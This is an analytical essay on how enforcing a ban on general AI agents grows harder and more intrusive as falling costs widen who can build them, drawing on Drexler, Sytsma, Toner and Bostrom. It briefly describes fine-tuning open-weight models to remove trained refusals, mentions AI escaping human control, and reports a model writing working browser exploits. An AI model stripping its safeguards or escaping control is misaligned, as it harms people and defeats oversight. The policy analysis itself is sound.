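# How enforcing a ban on AI agents changes as more people become able to build them

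## The proposed ban on general AI agents and the three kinds of enforcement

Some proposals for living safely with advanced artificial intelligence would permit AI services and forbid general AI agents. An AI service performs a bounded task on request, such as translating a document, and has no goals after the task ends. An AI agent pursues goals over many steps, choosing and taking actions with little human direction. A general agent can do this across most kinds of work. Supporters of a ban expect services to provide most of what people want from AI, and they consider general agents the systems most likely to escape human control.

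The enforcement such a ban requires depends on how many people could break it. If only a handful of laboratories can build a general agent, a few governments can agree on the rule and send auditors. If thousands of firms can build one, governments need a licensing system with inspectors and penalties. If millions of individuals can build one at home on ordinary computers, governments need to know what people do on their own machines, and a state with that knowledge could use it for much more than AI policy. According to the argument, enforcing the ban therefore takes away more liberty as more people become able to build agents, even if its text never changes.

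### Agents and services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), written for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, develops the distinction at length. Drexler started from how engineers make AI systems, whereas earlier studies of very capable AI had typically focused on a single machine, with goals of its own, that redesigns itself until it far exceeds human ability. Research and development consists of separate tasks, such as devising a training method, searching for a better network design, and testing the result, and developers can automate these piece by piece. Progress in AI can then speed up a great deal without any machine that improves itself. If this automation goes far enough, it produces what Drexler calls comprehensive AI services, a large collection of systems that together can do anything a general agent could do, including creating new services.

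His main example is a translation system, which takes in text and puts out text. It might draw on deep knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology and translate better than any human, but training it for quality and efficiency focuses all of that knowledge on the text at hand, because making plans about the wider world would only waste computation.

Drexler thinks a world of such systems would be easier to keep safe, and this is the case for keeping general agents out of it. A task with a definite end gives a system no reason to preserve itself or gather resources, as an open-ended goal might. Developers can test a stable product before releasing it, which they cannot do in the same way with a machine that keeps rewriting itself. They can also use one service to criticize another's proposals. A general agent puts all of these functions inside one opaque system, and Drexler accepts that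 the result could be catastrophic if its goals are wrong.

However, he uses "service" broadly, to include self-driving cars and other agents with stable, bounded tasks. A ban in the spirit of his report would therefore still allow a lot of software that plans and acts. It would target systems that are at once general, autonomous and open-ended in their goals.

Drexler himself did not propose a ban. He offered the services model partly to describe how AI was developing and partly as a recommendation, and he hoped that guidelines would be enough because the safe path was also the convenient one. But he conceded two points that raise the question of enforcement. First, anyone with sufficiently advanced services could use them to build a general agent, so services make it easier to build what a ban would forbid. Since many people want to create artificial general intelligence (AGI), he thought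 it likely that somebody would do so "unless actively prevented". Second, he saw "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. This makes a ban awkward to draft, because permitted services can combine into something that behaves like a forbidden agent, and a developer might break the law by accident. In a later post, which *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes, Drexler described the importance of concerns about agents as "assumed, not debated".

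### The incentive to build agents

How hard a ban is to enforce also depends on how many people want to break it. Drexler argued in 2019 that few would, because if services can already supply whatever a general agent could, the remaining incentive to build one appears "remarkably small". The blogger Scott Alexander, in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of Drexler's report, could not see why. He argued that a service that hands its plans to a human for approval gets less done than an agent that carries them out, and that this difference alone should eventually create pressure to build the agent.

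The independent writer Gwern had made the case in more detail in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which compares agents with "tool AIs" that only inform or predict and leave every action to people. One advantage of agents is speed. By Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, if a human accounts for a fraction *p* of the time a process takes, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/*p* times as fast. If a human supervisor takes up half of a trading firm's decision time, better software can at most double the firm's speed. The firm therefore gains more from removing the supervisor as its AI improves.

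The other advantage of agents is that they can become more intelligent. A system that can choose which data to study, which experiment to run next and how long to think about a problem will often learn more from the same resources than one that cannot. An agent can also do whatever a tool does by declining to act, but the reverse is not true. Gwern therefore regards a world with only tools as an unstable equilibrium, because anyone who switches to agents outcompetes the rest.

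Drexler's report offers a partial reply. He grants that markets and battlefields reward speed, and that people may therefore hand tactical decisions to AI. But he argues that quality matters more than speed in strategy, and that a system able to make an excellent decision could equally well suggest an excellent option to a person. This seems right for rare, important choices, but it is less reassuring about the many small commercial decisions where waiting for a person is the biggest disadvantage. In any case, AI companies are already trying to make their systems more agentic because it makes business sense and their users want it, according to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, an online supplement to a book on the dangers of AI.

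*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report for the research organization RAND, estimates how much growth an economy would forgo without AI agents. It compares two extreme cases from 2025 to 2045. In "Tool World", AI makes human workers and researchers more productive but never replaces them, so the size of the human population continues to limit growth. In "Agent World", AI systems can take over whole jobs, including research, and people can copy them as needed. Across many simulations with different assumptions, Agent World's economy grew an average of 3.8 percentage points a year faster than Tool World's, and by 2045 it was about 3.6 times as large.

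A few runs with explosive growth raise the average. The median gap was 2.6 percentage points, which, if steady for twenty years, would make one economy roughly 1.7 times as large as the other. Tool World did better in about 2 percent of runs, because agents were inefficient and computing power was scarce. Sytsma assumes that developers have solved the safety problems and that the transition costs little, so the results are an upper bound on the gains. Even so, a ban that costs a country close to 40 percent of its future income would need very firm support.

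That comparison is between one whole economy and another, but a single country may be even more tempted to defect while others abstain. Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, compares the situation with tax havens. Governments broadly agree that they would gain by keeping taxes on capital high everywhere, yet havens persist because each one profits when other countries keep their taxes high. Barnett expects the reward for defecting on AI to be far larger, perhaps enough to make one nation richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade.

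A ban on agents would therefore have to stop people with ordinary motives as well as malicious ones. The violator might be a terrorist, but might as easily be a trading firm looking for speed, a government afraid of falling behind, or a hobbyist curious whether it can be done. Drexler mentions "money-maximizers", agents set to earn money without limit, as a particularly difficult case.

### The argument in six premises

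In the statement below, a builder is any state, firm or person able to produce the kind of general agent the ban forbids.

1. The cost of building an agent of any given ability falls over time.
2. The number of builders therefore grows.
3. A single violation that nobody catches can do great harm.
4. Each method of enforcement works only up to some number of builders.
5. Enforcement therefore has to move from states to firms, and from firms to individuals.
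6. Enforcement against individuals requires monitoring so pervasive that it endangers political freedom.

Therefore, a ban meant to last will eventually either fail or put freedom at risk. A ban of five or ten years might expire while only a few people could build agents, in which case the argument would not apply to it. The argument also depends on the premise about harm. If an occasional violation did little damage, governments could enforce the ban loosely and tolerate some violations, as they do with tax evasion and burglary.

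### Earlier statements of the sequence

Writers on AI risk had described most of this sequence by 2023, though they were discussing bans on advanced AI in general. A short version appeared on the online Effective Altruism Forum in October 2022. *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (So8res, 2022) argued that, without a competent worldwide collaboration, whoever first reached AGI would have to stop everyone else from destroying the world with it. Haydn Belfield, who had written about agreements between rival AI powers, replied that planning for such an act was dangerous and that international agreement deserved more study.

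Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, replied on October 15. He said that as computing power becomes more available and methods more efficient, individual consumers should eventually be able to train a world-destroying AGI on a mass-market personal computer, and he asked how Belfield expected anyone to prevent that.

Belfield accepted the premise in his reply two days later. He wrote that dangerous AI would become affordable first to major states, then to smaller states and large companies, then to ever smaller groups, and finally to individuals, as many other technologies had. The remedies would follow the same order: agreement among the major states, then non-proliferation agreements, then "regulation and surveillance" to stop companies and individuals. He added that individuals running stolen models might matter more than individuals training their own, which would bring the last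 stage closer.

The two men disagreed mainly about whether there would be enough time for governance. Bensinger expected perhaps one to five years between the first AI able to match top human scientists and the point when no human scientist could keep up, and he thought most hopes for governance depended on having more like fifty. Belfield pointed out that states had concluded arms control agreements in less than five. Neither said much about what surveillance of individuals would do to a free society.

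Barnett made that the center of the case a year later. He argued that a lasting pause on AI would need strong global coordination, probably a world government, and that as the cost of training falls, it would also need intrusive surveillance. He thought controls on computer chips would not be enough, because small teams discover and publish more efficient methods. To stop them, the authorities would have to police what people ordinarily regard as free speech. He concluded that a pause of more than a few decades would plausibly require "a global police state", though he admitted this was uncertain. He cited the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose vulnerable world hypothesis leads to a similar conclusion about cheap and destructive technologies. *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay that refers readers to Barnett's, opposes a pause partly because of the same fear, and treats permanent global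 tyranny as an existential risk in its own right.

Belfield and Barnett thus share the same reasoning, but Belfield derives an agenda from it and Barnett concludes that the project should be dropped. The reasoning applies differently to a ban that covers only agents. Such a ban would leave a large, lawful AI services industry in place, and that industry would keep paying for better chips and methods, so costs would be more likely to fall than under a general pause. Violations would also be harder to detect, because building an agent may look much like building a service from the outside. But people who can buy good services have less reason to break the law, and governments may accept a narrower ban more easily.

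### What would refute each premise

The claim about falling costs would be false if the price of a given ability leveled off while individuals still couldn't afford it. This might happen if chips stopped improving and researchers ran out of more efficient methods. Governments might also cause it deliberately by restricting research on both chips and methods, though the ban would then cover much more than agents. The relevant measure is how the cost of reproducing an existing system's abilities changes from year to year. That cost can fall even while spending on the newest systems rises steeply.

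Falling costs may not increase the number of people able to build agents if expertise, data or specialized chips remain scarce. Drexler's view that agents offer little extra value, even if correct, would not refute the premise that more people will become able to build them, because it concerns how many will try. If millions of people could build agents, even a very small share willing to do so would be a large number.

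The premise about harm is false if one person's agent can do only local damage, for instance because defenders have far more AI, which is the hope behind Drexler's proposal for AI-run security services. A long record of illicit agents doing little harm would be only weak evidence against the premise, because those agents will have been less capable than the ones people fear.

A critic could refute the idea that every method of enforcement can cover only so many people by finding one whose cost and intrusiveness do not grow with the number it covers. Chips that run only approved software might qualify. A regulator would deal with a few manufacturers, however many customers they had, and might never have to enforce the ban against individuals directly.

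The sequence from states to firms to individuals also assumes that builders arrive in that order. If someone steals a laboratory's model, or a company publishes one that anyone can download and alter, the number of people able to build an agent could jump from a few to many within days, leaving no time to set up a licensing system. The forecast would then be wrong, and the problem of enforcing the ban against individuals would come sooner.

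The premise about freedom would be false if monitoring could cover everyone, reveal only attempts to build a forbidden agent, and be designed so that no later government could widen its use. Engineers might demonstrate the first two properties, but the third depends on politics and can't be demonstrated in advance. Someone could also accept all six premises and still support the ban because the alternative is worse. Barnett concedes this if an AI catastrophe is clearly imminent, but in 2023 he did not think the evidence came close to showing that one was.

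## How falling costs increase the number of possible builders

Training the best AI system available costs more every year, while matching a system that already exists costs less. *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research organization Epoch AI, estimates that the computing power used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and that the cost of training them grows 3.5 times a year. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) reports that OpenAI's language model GPT-3 needed at least $4.6 million of computing in 2020, and that two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that.

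### The frontier and fixed capabilities

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy analyst Helen Toner bases her argument on the difference between the frontier and a fixed capability. The frontier is the most capable systems at a given time. A policy aimed at the frontier, such as one meant to track progress toward AGI, can concentrate on the few projects with the largest computing clusters. A fixed capability is a set level of ability, such as being able to help a novice hack a power grid. The first project to reach that level may pay an enormous sum, but the price then drops, so a policy aimed at that capability has to cover more people each year. Toner says a task that once needed a world-class cluster can often run on a gaming laptop only a couple of years later.

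Toner illustrates the problem by supposing that technical advances kept reducing the amount of uranium, and the level of enrichment, needed for a small nuclear bomb. Inspectors would begin by watching enrichment plants and large stocks of material. But ordinary soil contains traces of uranium, so eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land. Inspections would become more invasive and less effective, even though the law against private bombs had not changed. Toner thinks AI is developing this way, although nuclear technology never did.

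Her argument concerns misuse by terrorists and criminals, and she explicitly leaves out the danger that an AI system escapes control. A ban on general agents is largely meant to prevent that danger, so her reasoning applies to it only if the ban also targets a fixed capability. On the most natural reading it does, because the law would forbid systems that can pursue open-ended goals across most kinds of work, and a system that fits this description now will still fit it in ten years, when it is far behind the frontier. Legislators could instead forbid only agents near the frontier. That would keep the number of regulated builders small, but each year it would legalize agents that had been too dangerous to allow the year before.

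### Why the price of a given ability falls

Costs are falling partly because chips are improving. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49 percent more performance each year between 2023 and 2025, after inflation, with a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and delivers roughly 200 times the performance.

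Hardware gains come in bursts, and a shortage can reverse them for people who rent chips. 정's Korean news report *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (2026) gives the hourly rent of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, as $3.28 in September, up from $2.69 a month earlier. Companies that could not get newer chips had turned to old ones. The newer B200 rented for $6.75 at that time and for $9.52 in late November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The two reports may rely on different price indexes, but a rise of that size would cancel most of a year's progress in hardware.

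Better algorithms and data matter more, because they reduce the computing that training requires. The rate is hard to measure, and *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay from Epoch AI, collects estimates that the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of anywhere from 1.1 to 300 a year. The essay's best guess is 10, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) estimates a factor of about 3, based on the prices of open models after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, guessed about 4 in 2025, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists his figure with similar ones.

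The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that favors strict limits on AI, estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of about 60 each year, a much faster rate than Epoch AI's best guess. For each level of ability, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* fits a line through the models that reached it with less computing than any before them. This is close to the rate that matters for enforcing a ban, since people who build an existing kind of agent are catching up. But the method depends on few data points, and Epoch AI warns in its essay that such lines have occasionally produced absurd rates, such as 30,000 times a year.

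According to the same essay, most of the improvement may come from better training data. One way to produce such data is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger model's abilities and used 3 percent of the computing that had gone into training it. Distillation helps followers in particular because it requires a model that already has the ability, which is one reason the price of an ability drops so quickly once somebody has reached it.

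Published knowledge also lowers the cost of building an agent. The first team to achieve something pays for the failed experiments, and a team that reads its paper or hires its staff can skip them. Leading AI companies now publish less than they once did, which slows the spread of knowledge, but they can't take back what is already public. Cryptography spread through both publication and cheaper hardware. Researchers described the RSA method of encryption in 1977, when few people had a computer that could run it, and by 1991 people could use it on home computers with a free program called PGP.

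When a company releases a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, it lowers costs for other builders more than any of the developments above. They no longer have to train the model themselves and pay only to download it.

### How far open-weight models trail the frontier

Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023, was the first open model to approach the frontier, according to SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up*. The most recent measurement of how far open models trail closed ones is from December 3, 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each major open-weight model's score on a broad index of tests and found when a publicly available closed model first matched it. The leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. At their release,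 Llama 3.1 405B had trailed by 71 days and DeepSeek-R1 by 130, so the lag has stayed between about two and six months since 2024, without shrinking steadily.

Other measures give somewhat different results. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026, on its own index of general ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses a measure closer to agency, the length of the tasks a model can complete by itself, and finds that open models reach a given length about 4.4 months after closed ones. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a gap of six to seven months in hacking.

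These figures may make the open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions but 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones, perhaps because developers tune their models to tests they can see. Raschka points out that AI companies may also have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released. Toner would call the lag an adaptation buffer, because society can use it to prepare. But even a year is less time than most legislatures need to pass a law and set up an agency.

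The best open-weight models are also too large for a home computer. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tomasz Tunguz. Stored at four bits each, they would fill about 1.4 terabytes of memory, which requires at least eighteen H100 chips. At September's prices, renting that many costs about $59 an hour. A small firm can easily afford this, and a hobbyist can afford it for an afternoon, but both would have to rent the chips from a cloud company. However, models small enough for a consumer graphics card catch up to a given level of frontier performance within a year or less, according to an August 2025 finding on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page.

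### A formula for the falling cost

Suppose a dollar buys *h* times as much computing each year, and better algorithms and data divide the computing that training requires by *a* each year. If the first developer to reach some ability paid C₀, the cost of reaching it *t* years later is

C(t) = C₀ / (h · a)^t

With *h* = 1.4 and *a* = 3, the cost of training an agent falls by a factor of 4.2 each year. An agent that cost $100 million to train would cost about $77,000 after five years, which a small business could afford, and about $1,000 after eight.

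These rates are only illustrative. The offer to match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price after two years implies a slower combined rate of about 3.2 per year. The table below repeats the calculation with Epoch AI's current figure for hardware, *h* = 1.49, and several values of *a*.

| Yearly gain from algorithms and data (*a*) | Cost after three years | Cost after five years | Time until the cost is $10,000 |
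|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (low end of Epoch AI's range) | $3.8 million | $430,000 | 8.4 years |
| 3 (Gundlach and colleagues) | $1.1 million | $56,000 | 6.2 years |
| 10 (Epoch AI's best guess) | $30,000 | $136 | 3.4 years |
| 50 (high end of Epoch AI's range) | $240 | 4 cents | 2.1 years |

The highest rates may be accurate for a year or two after a breakthrough, but they can't last for five years, because a $100 million agent would then cost four cents to train. Epoch AI's essay raises a similar doubt about its own best guess of tenfold a year. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which appeared almost six years earlier, yet their designs do not look that different. The rows with *a* = 2 and *a* = 3 are safer for forecasts over many years.

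The formula also covers only the cost of computing. A builder needs data and skilled people too, and salaries do not fall by a factor of four each year. A hobbyist could train an agent for $1,000 only if somebody had already published the data and a working training method, or if AI services could do the engineering.

### From cost to number of builders

The number of possible builders a price cut adds depends on how much money people and organizations have. Budgets are very unequal, and people often describe such inequality with a power law, in which the number of actors able to spend at least *x* is proportional to 1/*x*^α. With α = 1, cutting the cost to a tenth gives ten times as many possible builders.

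Suppose ten organizations can afford the $100 million agent. With α = 1 and the illustrative rates, about 13,000 actors can afford it after five years and almost a million after eight. With α = 0.5, the figures are about 360 and 3,100. The distribution of budgets therefore matters about as much as the speed of technical progress, though forecasters rarely discuss this distribution. Real budgets also don't follow a power law exactly. The number of actors who can afford the agent probably jumps once the price falls to a few thousand dollars, because a large share of households in rich countries could pay that much.

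By 2024, 29 organizations had trained 56 models with more computing than GPT-3, according to figures cited in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. If OpenAI was alone at that scale in 2020, the number of organizations more than doubled each year on average. This count leaves out anyone who matched GPT-3 with less computing, so it probably understates how many could reproduce its abilities. According to the paper, controls on a fixed level of capability could someday have to cover individual citizens.

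### Demand, tolerated access and the burden of enforcement

Most people who could afford to build an agent will not want to. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a RAND report from August, accounts for motive by modeling each actor as comparing an AI capability's value to them with the cost of acquiring it. An actor has a reason to acquire the capability when its value exceeds the cost. As the cost falls, more actors have that reason, even if how much each actor values the capability stays the same.

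The authorities will tolerate some access, for example by firms they have vetted. Falling costs raise private demand but give the authorities no reason to trust more people, so demand increasingly exceeds the access they tolerate. They have to deter, block or catch everyone who wants access but is not allowed it, and control fails when they cannot sustain that work.

The number of actors a government must restrain can grow faster than the cost of building an agent falls. Suppose that 1,000 actors value an agent at more than $1 million, that 100,000 value it at more than $10,000, and that the government tolerates 500 builders. If the cost of an agent falls from $1 million to $10,000, the number of actors to restrain rises from 500 to 99,500. That is a 199-fold increase from a 100-fold drop in cost.

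Sytsma concludes that a control regime fails only if three conditions hold at once, and that policy can influence two of them. The mechanism suggests that the conditions are roughly that the cost of acquiring the capability keeps falling, demand outgrows the access that the authorities tolerate, and the cost of enforcement rises faster than the authorities' resources. A single government can do little about worldwide progress in chips and algorithms, but it has more influence over how much access it tolerates and how it enforces the limit.

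Export controls and rules for cloud companies raise the cost of acquisition, but in Sytsma's model they change the decisions only of actors who were close to indifferent, and they delay the spread of agents for a limited time. Under the cost formula with the illustrative rates, a measure that doubles the price of building an agent delays its spread by about six months, and one that makes it ten times as expensive delays it by about nineteen months. With *h* = 1.49 and *a* = 10, the delays are about three and ten months. Sytsma recommends extending the delay with enforcement methods whose costs grow slowly as the number of actors rises, and using the time to control the other things people need to do harm with AI.

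Sytsma designed this stylized model for dangerous capabilities that the authorities want to keep from untrustworthy actors. Demand for general agents would be much broader, because an agent that can run a business is valuable to people with no bad intentions. The gap would therefore open earlier, while prices are still so high that only a terrorist or a hostile state would pay them for a weapon.

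### Four senses of building an agent

So far, "building" has meant training a model from scratch, the most expensive way to get an agent. Only a handful of companies can train frontier models. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to a note in Epoch AI's *Publications*, although that sum includes serving its customers.

A builder can also download an open-weight model and briefly train it further on examples of the desired behavior, such as carrying out long plans or complying with requests that the original developer taught it to refuse. This takes some expertise and a small fraction of the computing used to train the original model. Thousands of firms and university groups can probably do it, along with many skilled amateurs.

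Some people will not need to train a model to build an agent. They can write a program that gives an existing model a goal, connects it to tools such as a web browser and a command line, and returns the result of each action to the model so it can choose the next one, until the goal is reached. If the model is good enough, the result is a working agent. Tens of millions of people know enough programming to write a simple version, and AI coding services can write one for everyone else. The agent's abilities are limited by the quality of the underlying model, and judging by Mozilla's figures, that limit seems to be rising quickly. Closed models can handle tasks that take a person eight to twelve hours, and open models reach the same point about four months later.

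Anyone with an account can configure a hosted agent, which runs on a company's computers. The user describes a goal in ordinary language and gives the agent access to email or a bank account. Hundreds of millions of people could do this, far more than could build an agent in any other way. But a ban is easiest to enforce against hosted agents, because the company can refuse to run them.

The number of possible builders therefore depends on how a legislature defines building. If the ban covers only training from scratch, few people will be able to break it for years, but others can get around it by downloading a model and writing some code. If it also covers software that makes an open-weight model act on its own, millions of people can already break it, and the only limit on what they build is the capability of the available models. The gradual fall in costs that the formula predicts then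 matters less than a few companies' decisions to release their weights. Belfield's point about stolen models applies equally to models that companies release.

### The shrinking footprint

Cheaper agents are also harder to detect. AI projects leave visible traces such as chips, electricity use, buildings and staff, and those of frontier projects are enormous. The largest known AI data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of about 1.5 million H100 chips, according to Epoch AI. The biggest sites draw nearly a gigawatt, enough for roughly a million American homes, and take about two years to build.

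The amount of hardware needed to build the $100 million agent shrinks along with the price. At $3.28 an hour, $100 million rents about 14,000 chips for three months. If each draws 700 watts, they use about ten megawatts before cooling, which an electricity company would notice. Five years later, at the illustrative rates, the agent costs $77,000. If chips still cost the same per hour, that rents eleven of them for three months, and they would fit in a cupboard. After eight years, the agent costs $1,000, which rents one chip for about two weeks. With α = 1, the number of possible builders grows from ten to almost a million over those eight years.

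*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) calls AI development "fundamentally unverifiable", in contrast to nuclear weapons, which require large enrichment facilities and detectable materials. That is too strong for frontier models, because nobody can hide a gigawatt data center, but it becomes more accurate as a capability gets older and takes less compute to reproduce. A law that applies only above a set amount of training compute would also miss more and more of the agents it was meant to cover.

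Retraining a model or connecting it to tools leaves even less to find. Both use the same rented chips as ordinary AI services, for about as long, and an inspector could not tell their purpose from the electricity bill. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) likewise predicts that the spread of AI will involve vastly more actors than the spread of nuclear weapons did, and will be less visible to regulators. But it predicts that AI will spread gradually, with effects that add up as those of climate change do, and argues that AI is unlikely to produce a "vulnerable world" of the kind Bostrom describes.

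### Whether capable agents will stay expensive

The best agents may never become cheap. The writer Anton Leicht, in *Cut Off*, points out that frontier capabilities have been getting more expensive for years, and argues that anyone competing with economic rivals or defending against attackers needs the best AI, not just good AI. If this is right, efficiency gains don't help people who can't afford frontier AI. An illicit agent that is three years old might also be harmless if banks, hospitals and the police use much better systems. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* also says that controls based on relative performance may remain feasible for longer than those based on absolute performance.

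Running an agent costs money, and so does training it. Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the recent progress on difficult tests came from models that were more expensive to run. An individual who can afford to run one copy of an agent is also far weaker than a company that can afford to run a million. But running costs, like training costs, are falling. The same study found that the price of a given level of performance falls five- to tenfold a year, so a task that costs $1,000 now would cost between $100 and $200 a year later.

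The fall in training costs may also slow down because some technical improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In one set of experiments described in Epoch AI's essay, the transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at a small scale and 26 times as efficient with thirty times as much computing. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, explains that such an algorithm might double efficiency in a small run and multiply it a thousandfold in a very large one. Reproducing an old capability takes less computing each year, so the training runs shrink toward the scale where these improvements help least. The value of *a* would then fall over time and the cost curve would flatten.

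This is a good reason to distrust the bottom rows of the table, but a weaker reason to expect few builders. The experiments used small training runs, and their results may not hold at the scale of modern models. More importantly, scale does not matter to someone who downloads a model that a large company has already trained. People could keep doing this unless companies stopped releasing such models and nobody stole them.

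The frontier will probably remain limited to a few developers, so an increase in the number of builders matters only if agents well behind the frontier can still do serious harm. Recent evidence from hacking suggests that they can. When developers repair a security flaw, the repair often becomes public before users receive the update. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model six to seven months behind the frontier in hacking, had used such repairs to the Firefox browser to identify the flaws and write working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

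## Why more builders require more reliable detection

A police force that prevented 99 percent of burglaries would be remarkably successful. A ban on general agents with the same record could still fail if millions of people were able to build one and a single illicit agent could do enormous damage. Nick Bostrom examined this problem in 2019 for technologies of any kind.

### The urn of inventions

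Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* compares human creativity to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been gray, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it.

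In 1933 Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons. To show what a black ball might look like, Bostrom imagines that anyone could instead cause a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

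In this "easy nukes" story, Szilard first tries secrecy. But he has to explain the danger to persuade other physicists not to publish, and every explanation spreads the idea. The government then closes physics departments, and the dismissed physicists wonder why until some of them work it out. Next it confiscates glass and batteries, but people hide some. After a few cities are destroyed, the authorities turn to paid informants, raids on homes and continuous digital monitoring. Bostrom considers this the optimistic version. In the pessimistic one, society breaks down into factions fighting a nuclear civil war.

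The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that the urn contains at least one black ball. Stated more exactly, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization has left what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. He gives this condition, which describes the present world, three features:

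- States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch and intervene reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for individuals or small groups to do something illegal, even something that over 99 percent of people strongly oppose.
- The world has a limited capacity for global governance. It has no reliable way to get states to cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
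- Motives are diverse. Many people and states pursue money, power or comfort, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Devastation means the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop of more than 50 percent in global economic output that lasts over a decade. Bostrom set the threshold below extinction because he wanted to know when a catastrophe would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to far more surveillance or a world government. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

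### Four kinds of vulnerability

Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario illustrates a Type-1 vulnerability, in which destruction becomes so easy that the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves, makes devastation extremely likely. A technology that is harder to use can be just as dangerous if it is more destructive. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If they could spend that year making a pathogen that kills billions, Bostrom expects that civilization would probably fall within a few years, because only one such group would have to succeed.

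In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors can devastate civilization and have incentives to do so. Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which submarines are easy to track and missile launches are hard to detect, so whichever superpower strikes first survives almost unharmed. This could end in war even if neither government is evil, because each has good reason to fear the other. He mentions AI as a possible real case, since competition could force the leading developer of a superintelligent machine to choose between launching it before it is safe and losing the lead to somebody more reckless.

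A Type-2b vulnerability arises when many actors each gain from doing something slightly damaging and the damage adds up. An example is a hypothetical climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than ours, in which ordinary driving and farming would heat the planet by 15 or 20°C.

Type-0 covers accidents. In 1954, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not take part in the reaction. During the Second World War, American scientists had calculated that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. If they had made their mistake in that calculation instead, and a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, the first nuclear test would have ended human history in 1945.

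A general agent could fit any of these descriptions. A terrorist might direct one, two governments might race to build one, a million small businesses might each run a slightly careless one, or a well-intentioned laboratory might misjudge one.

### Matching the remedy to the number of builders

Bostrom considers four ways to stabilize a vulnerable world:

1. restrict technological development
2. change the distribution of people's motives
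3. establish extremely effective preventive policing
4. establish effective global governance

He thinks halting technology altogether would mean permanent stagnation, which he considers an existential catastrophe in itself. But he favors slowing particularly dangerous lines of research while speeding up protective ones. A ban on agents is a narrow restriction of this kind, and enforcing it still requires policing and governance.

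Changing people's motives would do little to prevent destruction if it became easy. Bostrom estimates that halving the "apocalyptic residual", the people willing to devastate civilization, would reduce the risk by perhaps 5 or 10 percent. Nobody knows in advance whether devastating civilization with a new technology would take one willing person, hundreds, or many thousands. Halving the number of willing people lowers it by about 0.3 orders of magnitude, so if the uncertainty spans three to six orders of magnitude, the halving changes the outcome in only 5 to 10 percent of the possibilities.

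Whether policing or governance is the right remedy depends on who holds the technology. If a handful of states hold it, they need a body that can forbid the act and inspect all of them, because the governments themselves are the likely violators and even perfect police inside each country would not stop them. If millions of individuals hold it, a treaty alone is not enough. Each state also has to find and stop violators among its own residents, who never signed the treaty. Firms fall between these two cases.

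Bostrom's typology has no separate category for a group of thousands of firms. They most resemble the polluters in his climate example, since they act for profit and regulators can hold them accountable afterwards. He thinks it is tolerable for a few polluters to escape regulation. A licensing system for AI firms could also miss a few violators, but only while no single firm's violation could be catastrophic.

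Bostrom's analysis also corrects the argument by showing that enforcement must still cover states when it extends to individuals. If one person could release a pathogen that kills billions, a single state that declined to monitor its residents, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, would endanger everyone else. Policing individuals everywhere therefore depends on strong agreement among states, which is harder to reach because governments now have to agree on how to police their own citizens.

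### The interception rate

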